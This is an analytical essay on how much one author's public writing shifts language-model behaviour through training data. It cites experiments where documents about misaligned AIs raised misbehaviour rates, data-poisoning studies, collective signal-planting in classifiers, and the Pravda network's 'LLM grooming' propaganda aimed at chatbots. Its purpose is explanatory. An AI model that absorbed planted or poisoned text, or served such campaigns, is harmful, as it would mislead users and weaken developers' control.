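| Aligned AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | −36 | −8.5 | −22 |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | −39 | −101 | −11 |
| Aligned AIs, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | −44 | −114 | −20 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | +6 | +1.4 | −8 |
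| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | +23 | +60 | +10 |
| Misaligned AIs, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | +29 | +75 | +11 |

Before post-training, text about aligned AIs added late in training had 12 to 13 times as much effect per token as the same kind of text spread throughout training. For text about misaligned AIs, the factor was more than 40. In both cases, the effect of the late text had less time to fade.

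The advantage is less clear after post-training. Alignment documents used in midtraining alone then had only half the effect of documents used throughout training, so the early text had an effect that did not show up in the first measurement. Yet documents added in the final stage had nearly the same effect as those used throughout. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tice and colleagues have no full explanation for the pattern.

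The effect also didn't grow in proportion to the text's concentration, which is further evidence of diminishing returns. The synthetic documents made up 1% of midtraining and half of the final stage, but this fiftyfold increase lowered the rate before post-training by only 5 more points.

Including our post in midtraining would increase its effect more than writing a little more would, though authors can't choose this. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. If 1% of a midtraining corpus moves the rate by 39 points and the effect is linear, the post would move it by about 0.00005 points before post-training. That is still tiny, but about 160 times the estimate for a post that appears once in a 15-trillion-token corpus.

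Developers can use text late in training far more effectively than bloggers can, because they can write all of it for the purpose and train the model on it in a separate stage. The first set of stories that Kutasov and colleagues used to reduce misbehaviour contained only about as much text as 11,000 blog posts.

### When a group coordinates

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what people can achieve by changing their data together. It considers a company that trains a classifier on its users' data, for example to label freelancers' résumés by skill. A single user has almost no influence on the classifier, so a group of users agrees to add the same signal to their résumés, such as an unusual character that readers won't notice, and to pair it with a label of their choice. The group succeeds if the classifier then gives that label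 to new résumés that contain the signal.

Two quantities largely determine the result. The group's share of all users is α (alpha), and ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary résumés that would contain the signal anyway. A small ξ means that the signal is nearly unique. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of how predictions change the behaviour they predict, gives the result in its simplest form:

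success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ

An ideal classifier gives each résumé the label most common among résumés exactly like it, so it can fail the group only where other people's résumés with the signal outnumber the group's. Other people's résumés with the signal are at most (1 − α) × ξ of the data, and the group's are α, so the share of failures is at most (1 − α) × ξ / α.

A group that makes up 0.5% of users succeeds at least 98% of the time if one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the signal. The guarantee falls to 80% if one in 1,000 does, and there is no guarantee if one in 100 does. In that last case, the group would need about 9% of all users to guarantee 90% success.

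Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés and a small language model that assigned up to ten IT skills to each. In more than 2,000 training runs, a group that could change both text and labels gained consistent control with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. A group that could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. Even then, the group could get the label onto the model's list of skills but not reliably into first place.

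Much of this difficulty comes from competing evidence. Smaller groups succeeded when the team replaced some of the labels with random ones, which made the rest of a résumé a weaker guide to its label. Longer training also helped smaller groups.

Unlike the freelancers, who can put their signal into any résumé they later submit, a blogger can't put a signal into a stranger's question to a chatbot. Trying to change the answers everybody gets is like using a signal that every résumé already contains, so ξ is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing until the group supplies more than half of the data. A smaller group has no special leverage, but it may still have some effect, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers rather than always choosing the majority's.

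If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is 0, and the formula guarantees success for a group of any size, even one person, because the theorem assumes an ideal classifier fitted to the exact distribution of the data. Real models learn from repeated examples. Around a hundred résumés were enough for Hardt and colleagues' classifier, and somewhere between 100 and 250 documents were enough in the poisoning experiments.

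Later studies have also found that individuals have limited influence on a model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a music recommender built on the same type of network as language models. Adding a song to many playlists made the recommender suggest it more often, while changing one playlist had little effect.

Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on recommenders and on language models that classify text. Some groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when another group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, point out that real movements usually consist of several groups that share a broad aim but differ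 in size and strategy. They derive guarantees that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. People who write about AI are even less organized than these groups, and the results are for classifiers rather than chatbots that write their own answers.

Hardt and colleagues also consider why anyone would join a group. Suppose joining costs c, success is worth S, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ (gamma) of the benefit. Joining pays only if

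S > c ÷ (1 − γ)

If freelancers must use the signal to benefit from it, γ is low and joining can be worth the effort. But everyone who uses a more honest assistant benefits, whether or not they wrote anything, so γ is close to 1 and no level of success would make writing worthwhile for a selfish author. Authors need another reason to write, such as concern for other people or the ordinary rewards of having readers.

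### What this means for different posts

If our post argues that assistants should admit when they have guessed, it joins a very large body of text. The share calculation, which is the best guide here, puts the post's effect between a few ten-millionths and about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, depending mostly on the size of the corpus and when the model trains on the post. These numbers come from a test of misaligned choices, so they are only a rough indication for other dispositions. A clear, concrete post might have several times the effect of a vague one of the same length, but it would still be a small part of what the model learns about honesty.

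A new argument is more likely to affect a model's answer if the question is little discussed. Suppose only 19 other pages discuss what an assistant should do when it finds a mistake in a translation it gave the same user last month. Our post would be 5% of the relevant pages, whether the corpus has one trillion tokens or 15 trillion. But the model may not learn much from 20 pages. In the trivia tests by Kandpal and colleagues, a large model usually missed facts that had only about ten relevant documents, and an argument is harder to learn than a fact. The model might instead answer from what it has learned about mistakes in general.

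Few users will ask about old translations, either. If people asked about each subject as often as others wrote about it, the smaller number of answers would cancel out the larger effect on each one. An author therefore gains most by writing about a question that many users ask but few people have written about.

A post can have much more influence if others repeat it in their own words. Developers delete most exact reprints, but summaries, replies and paraphrases usually survive. If 250 people each wrote a post of the same length making our author's point about guesses, their combined effect under the share calculation would be about 0.002 points in the smaller corpus and 0.00008 in the larger one. If they made the argument about translations instead, they would supply more than 90% of the text on that question. Their 250 posts would also match the number of documents that worked in the poisoning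 experiments, though those documents all taught one simple pattern.

In either case, the original author shares the influence with the 250 people who took up the idea. Some of them might have thought of it anyway, so the author contributed only the difference between what those people wrote and what they would have written without the post.

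## Whether every careful author has some weight

Several well-known writers have concluded that everyone who writes in public has a say in what AI systems become, though an author could take a shift of a few ten-millionths of a percentage point as proof that posting is pointless. The writers' argument has three premises.

1. Public posts enter the training data of language models.
2. Training data shape how the models tend to behave.
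3. Each text in the data contributes to that effect.

If all three premises hold, every author has some weight. The claim that careful authors have more weight needs another premise, because none of the three distinguishes a careful post from a careless one of the same length.

### Voting on the future of the shoggoth

The best-known version comes from an interview in which Gwern told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who write are "voting on the future of the Shoggoth". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and people who follow AI jokingly use the name for large language models, which humans find just as hard to understand. Each token a person writes is a vote because training makes a model predict it. Gwern argues that a preference people never express online doesn't exist for the AI. He also says that the influence of anyone outside AI labs and a few key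 roles "rounds off to 0", and he seems to see writing as one of the few ways such people can still have influence.

Gwern thinks the timing matters too. Future models will train partly on text that earlier models produced, so a post that enters the data now could affect all the models that follow. In his essay on writing more online, he says he would pay to make sure his website is in the training data.

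The economist Tyler Cowen made a more practical case in a January 2025 Bloomberg column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. He says he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects many others to do the same, so he argues that persuading the models "even a smidgen" extends a writer's influence. He also advises writers to be nice to AIs in case the models have learned to return favours, though he admits that this is conjecture. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* quotes the philosopher Craig Warmke, who can't understand academics who would rather have a $100 cheque than influence over widely used models.

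Dan Kagan-Kans is less certain in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, his American Scholar essay about these writers. He thinks the question is whether influence on today's models compounds as AI improves or becomes diluted. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher he interviewed, says that if it is diluted, a "rather uninspiring amount of influence" might remain.

### Who gets in, and who decides

The first premise is false, because crawlers miss some posts and filters discard others. Even our post, which is in English on an open site, would have had only about a one-in-three chance of getting into Olmo 3's pretraining data. A proponent can reply that a one-in-three chance of an effect still amounts to a third of the effect on average. That reply doesn't apply to a novelist whose publisher keeps every page behind a paywall, unless other people quote her.

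The evidence for the second premise is good for large bodies of text, although post-training often weakens or overrides the effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that developers are likely to intervene most on the subjects where authors most want to persuade. His example is an essay arguing for atheism. Religion is too sensitive for a company to leave to the training corpus, so developers will train their models to be neutral. Even if they didn't, he expects their other training to affect the models' religious opinions, and he says training for helpfulness already pulls models towards Buddhism.

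However, developers can't have a policy on everything. A company may well have decided how its assistant talks about God without considering what the assistant should do when it finds a mistake in last month's translation. Authors have a better chance of influencing the questions developers haven't considered.

A developer's tests could cancel an author's contribution to a model's honesty. Suppose a company keeps training its assistant until the assistant admits to guessing in 95% of test cases. If thousands of posts had raised the starting rate from 60% to 61%, the company would reach its target slightly sooner, but the final rate would still be 95%. The posts could then affect the finished assistant's honesty only in situations the tests don't cover.

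### From an average to a single post

Suppose 1,000 posts, each by a different author, together raise the rate at which a model admits to guessing by 1 percentage point, or 0.001 points each on average. Each post might have contributed that amount, or 50 posts might have contributed 0.02 points each while the other 950 did nothing. Or 550 posts might have raised the rate by 0.01 points each while 450 lowered it by the same amount. The average is the same in all three cases, but in the third, nearly half the authors made the model less likely to admit to guessing.

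Authors can't easily tell whether their post will make a model behave better or worse. Documents about badly behaved AIs may even have helped in OpenAI's experiment, and a post saying that assistants never present guesses as facts might backfire if the model doesn't learn the negation.

Almost every post in the training data has an effect in the literal sense that it changes the model's weights slightly. But a soup recipe changes them too, and most of the change may have nothing to do with what the text is about. If any change to the weights counts as influence, the recipe has as much influence on what the model learns about honest assistants as our post does.

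An author presumably wants a post to have a systematic effect, one that would remain after averaging over many training runs with and without the post. Most clear posts on a subject plausibly have one. But a single post's effect on a general disposition would be far too small for any existing experiment to measure, so the third premise rests on extrapolation from large groups of documents.

### Multiplying a very small number

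AI Futures Project calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" because there are already thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people.

A proponent can accept this and reply that a very large number of people use the models. The reply resembles a familiar argument for voting. Suppose a voter in a close election has a one-in-10-million chance of casting the deciding vote, and the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $100. Deciding the election for that candidate would be worth $30 billion, so the vote has an expected value of $3,000, even though it will almost certainly not change the result.

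We can do the same for our post, which appears once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, using the estimate that it changes one answer in 320 million. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and might present a guess as a fact in one of every 1,000.

| Step | Answers in a year |
|---|---|
| All answers | 365 billion |
| Answers where the model might pass off a guess | 365 million |
| Changed if the post is in the training data | 1.1 |
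| After allowing for a one-in-three chance of inclusion | 0.4 |
| After post-training, if 22 of every 36 points survive | 0.2 |

Five such posts would together change about one answer a year. That estimate is probably too high, because it comes from documents that researchers wrote to suit the test. A post that a developer selected for midtraining might change about 180 answers before post-training and 50 after it, but developers select few posts for that stage.

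The reply therefore shows that the expected effect isn't zero, but not that it's large. If our post has 200 human readers and persuades one of them to check two chatbot answers that turn out to be wrong, it has already done more good than the model's training on it is likely to do in several years.

### What the calculation assumes

The multiplication works only if the model's behaviour changes in proportion to the amount of text, at least on average. Suppose instead that a model becomes 10 points more likely to admit to guessing once 500,000 posts recommend it, and that fewer posts have no effect. An author who thinks any total up to a million is equally likely has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the post that reaches the threshold. The expected effect is

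10 points × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 points

which is the same as if a million posts had contributed equally to the 10 points. The author's uncertainty has smoothed out the threshold. But if the author knows that there will be between 600,000 and 700,000 posts, the model will reach the threshold without theirs, and their post adds nothing. If there will be between 100,000 and 200,000, the post adds nothing either, because the total will fall short. A voter in a landslide is in the same position.

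Diminishing returns can also make the average misleading. If the first tenth of the posts on a subject produces 90% of the effect, each of those posts has nine times the average effect, and each later post has one ninth of the average. An author who writes about a new subject could then have 81 times as much influence as one who writes the same number of words about a subject many others have already covered.

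Gwern's point about timing also rests on an assumption about how much of an effect each generation of models passes on to the next. After five generations, the effect would be about 7.6 times as large if each generation passed on one and a half times the shift it inherited, but only about 3% of its original size if each passed on half. Nobody has measured this rate for a disposition. Models are increasingly trained on machine-written text, so some inheritance is likely, but the traces of single documents fade quickly, and developers choose which machine-written text to use.

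Kagan-Kans also compares writing for AI to voting, but without the multiplication. People vote without expecting to affect the result, he says, because it matters morally to send their wishes into the world. This may be a good reason to write, but it would apply even if the post had no effect, so it isn't evidence that the post has one.

### Warnings about AI

If an author's hopes for a model influence it a little, so do the author's warnings. An author can't consistently claim that their helpful posts have influence but that their warnings that AIs may deceive people are too small a part of the training data to matter.

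Even if a warning did as much harm as a good post does good, it would spoil about one answer in five years. The actual harm is probably smaller, judging by the experiments of Tice and colleagues. If the warning leads a few people to test a system before they release it, that benefit could easily outweigh the harm. AI Futures Project makes the same comparison and judges that the benefit of getting people to think about the future of AI is much larger.

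The group also objects to asking the public to keep quiet. It compares an AI whose behaviour depended on stray stories to a self-driving car that goes wherever the sum of all human text sends it, while its passengers beg everyone not to mention Death Valley. The group's remedy is to build a better car, and it seems right that the builders should be the ones to act, but this doesn't show that the stories have no effect in the meantime.

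Some warnings may be riskier than others. An expert the group consulted was more concerned about text that describes how one named model behaves than about text on AIs in general, because a later model might identify with the named one. Gwern gives an example involving a person. Kevin Roose is a journalist who published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, and according to Gwern, later models from several companies are hostile to Roose because they associate him with that conversation. This is an anecdote, and any effect probably came from the many pages that discussed the conversation rather than from one article.

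*Writing for LLMs So They Listen* recommends saying that a chatbot's bad answer is wrong before quoting it. During training, a model predicts a text in order, so if the correction comes afterwards, the model has to predict the bad answer without any sign that it is bad.

In the same essay, Gwern advises against writing flattering prophecies, such as fiction that poses as a description of a real AI, arguing that a prophecy fulfils itself only if the reader believes it and that models can usually tell such texts are fake. Tice and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since their invented news reports about well-behaved AIs had a strong effect. But they used billions of tokens of such text, more than any individual could write by hand.

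### Scott Alexander's dilemma

Alexander doubts that an essay can influence a future model's opinions. If the model takes a weighted average of everything in its corpus, his argument for atheism will have almost no effect next to thousands of years of writing on religion. A few people might gain influence by publishing 5,000 related novels each, but everyone else would be irrelevant. If the model thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligent one will go far beyond anything in his essay. So an essay can matter only if the model does something between averaging and thinking for itself, and he asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that.

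The averaging half of the dilemma is strongest for old and popular questions, and weaker for those that few people have written about. The reasoning half assumes that a good enough thinker could work out whatever the essay contains. That is plausible for an argument. For example, a capable model could probably work out that an assistant should admit to guessing, since users can't otherwise tell which answers to check. But unless someone recorded it, the model could not know that a particular nurse spent an hour looking for a drug trial that a chatbot had invented, or that she would have preferred no answer at all. Gwern says in the interview that an AI can't eat ice cream for you, meaning that however intelligent it is, it can't know which flavour you like unless you tell it. He therefore tries to write down preferences and judgements rather than material that a future model could produce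 without him.

This answer supports a weaker claim than the one Alexander attacks. A reasoning model could use the nurse's report as evidence without giving any weight to her opinion of what assistants should do. Her report would be one of many, and the model would presumably assess how typical it was.

Values are a harder case, because two equally good reasoners can reach different conclusions if they start by caring about different things. The text that shapes a model's starting values might therefore matter however well the model reasons later. Kagan-Kans thinks influence on a much smarter being is unlikely except on simple, clear moral questions that don't depend much on intelligence. But people have written the most about simple moral questions, so the averaging half of the dilemma applies to them.

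Alexander is also uneasy about succeeding. He thinks a liberal society needs some shared basic values, such as freedom and fairness, within which people choose their own ways of life. An AI that consulted people about their values would already need the basic ones, and he doesn't want to impose his other preferences on anyone. Even if an AI did poll humanity on a few open moral questions, he suspects that a short list of someone's opinions would serve as well as their whole writing career. When someone with connections at major AI companies asked him to recommend books for a collection meant to teach models wisdom, he couldn't think of any.

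### Why care should count

Next-token prediction does not reward care as such, because the loss on a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as the loss on a true one. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accordingly advises people to write more than they normally would and to publish where crawlers can access their work.

Suppose a developer's filter selects a careful post and includes it seven times, while a careless post appears once, and each copy of the careful post has three times the effect. The careful post then has as much effect as 21 careless ones. That would be a large advantage over a person writing careless posts, but a program can generate 21 of them in minutes. A careful author can outweigh such a program only if influence depends on something other than the amount of text.

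Quality filters can help careful writers, though Olmo 3's might score a fluent invention as highly as a clear explanation that took a week to research. Removing duplicates helps them more, since it deletes most of the copies that make it easy to add volume. But a machine can get around this by paraphrasing the same point a thousand times.

Originality protects a post better against paraphrase, because rival texts have to contain the same observation. Gwern recommends recording failed attempts, surprising cases and the practical knowledge that people in a trade take for granted, and avoiding politics and current news, which others will cover anyway. He sees no harm in a quick rant full of spelling mistakes, but warns against spending days polishing an essay that an older model could have written. He also suspects that fiction influences models less per token than nonfiction, since a model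 that has learned all about Harry Potter doesn't treat its magic as real when giving advice. He presents all this as speculation, and the experiments with stories about kind AIs gave mixed results.

Careful work influences models most when other people take it up. Goedecke's example is "glue work", a term for the unrewarded coordination that holds a team together, which the engineer Tanya Reilly popularized in a talk. Far more people have used the term than have heard or read the talk, so Reilly's own text is a tiny part of any model's training data on the subject. When someone asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the term immediately. The philosopher Andrew Richmond, commenting on Daily Nous, makes the same point about Cowen, whose ideas influence models because so many people cite and debate him, regardless of what he writes for the AIs. Richmond concludes that authors gain this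 kind of influence by trying to convince humans that an idea is right and important, not by trying to influence models.

This is the best reason to think that care increases an author's weight, but it favours authors who already have readers. A careful post gets no benefit if nobody discusses it, and a memorable phrase may give a careless post the full benefit.

### Pages that a model finds by search

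A chatbot with web search can use a post that had no effect on its weights. The post then competes with the other results for one query instead of with trillions of training tokens. If 1,000 people ask about mistakes in old translations and the chatbot opens our post for 100 of them, the post may affect 100 answers, compared with less than one in the training calculation. The author's care also matters more here, because the model has the whole argument in its context and can compare it with other pages.

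According to Kagan-Kans, public relations firms already write for this purpose, using clear structure and many headings, and have found that chatbots tend to favour high-quality outlets. Goedecke doubts that being nice to AIs, as Cowen advises, helps any more than complimenting Google would help a page rank higher in its search results.

The value of a single page in a thinly covered area also attracts people with worse motives. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network mostly republishes Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according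 to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

If the articles averaged 400 words, a year's output would come to about 1.9 billion tokens, roughly a third of what Tice and colleagues added to their corpus. Much of that output is copied, though, so a pipeline like Olmo 3's would remove a lot of it before training.

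NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids* reports a much lower rate from a smaller test in April 2025. Its researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on the network's claims, from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while noting that the claim was disputed or unverified. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as false.

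All 34 answers that cited the network responded to narrow questions whose details closely matched its stories, and none to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. The test was small, and because the chatbots were connected to search engines, it can't show whether the articles had changed any model's weights. It does suggest that adding one accurate page on a neglected question may do more good than adding a thousand on a famous one.

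### Language and power

Governments that control the press have a stronger method than flooding the web, because they can also keep competing text off it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies in *State media control influences large language models* indicating that government control of the media already affects what models write, through their training data. In two audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English.

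These audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later tested newer models and reports that they complete phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates. Better models also complete unseen text more often, so part of the increase may not come from memorization.

An ordinary author's post also carries more weight in a language with fewer pages. If a corpus holds 10 million pages in some language, a post has about 300 times the share of those pages that it would have of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion documents. It might noticeably affect answers in that language, but fewer people will ask for them. Many posts are filtered out before training. Olmo 3's language filter would discard Gwern's imagined ideal text, an account of building a fence, written in an African language that hardly exists online, with the rejected materials, the tricks for digging and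 the gossip of the neighbours who eventually help.

Platforms' licensing deals and crawler blocks make authors' weight still more unequal, however careful the authors are. The comparison with voting therefore fails in a basic respect. Elections aim to give each voter one equal vote, but a training corpus gives most of its weight to people who are quoted by others and write a lot in English on open sites.

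### Writers who don't want the weight

Writers can influence a model without having agreed to it. For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 North American writers, including novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers. Most objected to companies collecting their work, for varying reasons, but several were happy to contribute.

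One novelist who had never used a language model thought influencing how the machine thinks might be a better way to be remembered in history than an encyclopedia entry. Some writers from racial groups under-represented in literature and in models' output wanted their work included to make the models more diverse. A Black writer feared the opposite, that mixing everyone's work would produce supposedly universal art that serves people already in power.

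Others objected to losing the context of their work. An essayist who had written during several stages of a gender transition trusted human readers who could see when each essay appeared, but worried about how people might use a model trained on all the essays. The concern is reasonable, since training text often carries no date. A fantasy novelist did not want her earlier books to fix her style at a stage she had outgrown.

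Many of the writers wanted consent or payment as a sign of respect, and the small size of each contribution undermines both. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, each document would earn 32 cents. One journalist told Gero and colleagues that she didn't want a cheque for 23 cents, and another writer argued that a payment so small would not be compensation. A third suggested using grants or taxes to offset the disruption to the profession, which would avoid pricing each text.

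Gwern says that people who don't write are giving up their role in the future. Some commenters on Daily Nous would accept that. One would rather work in obscurity, like the lens-grinding philosopher Spinoza, than let technology companies use his thoughts. Another wants to write his ideas down and doesn't mind if they don't last. Neither has miscalculated how much influence an author is likely to have. A change of one answer in five years is a weak reason to override a principle, and Warmke's argument assumes that an author regards influence over a company's product as a benefit.

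For the same reason, one author's refusal has almost no effect on a developer. If all the careful writers on a subject withdrew their work, the model would learn about it from whoever remained, and both the developer and the public would notice. Gero and colleagues recommend that writers organize politically to decide how others may use their work. Such a group could bargain over consent and payment, and offer its members' writing to projects they support, such as models for teaching people to read.
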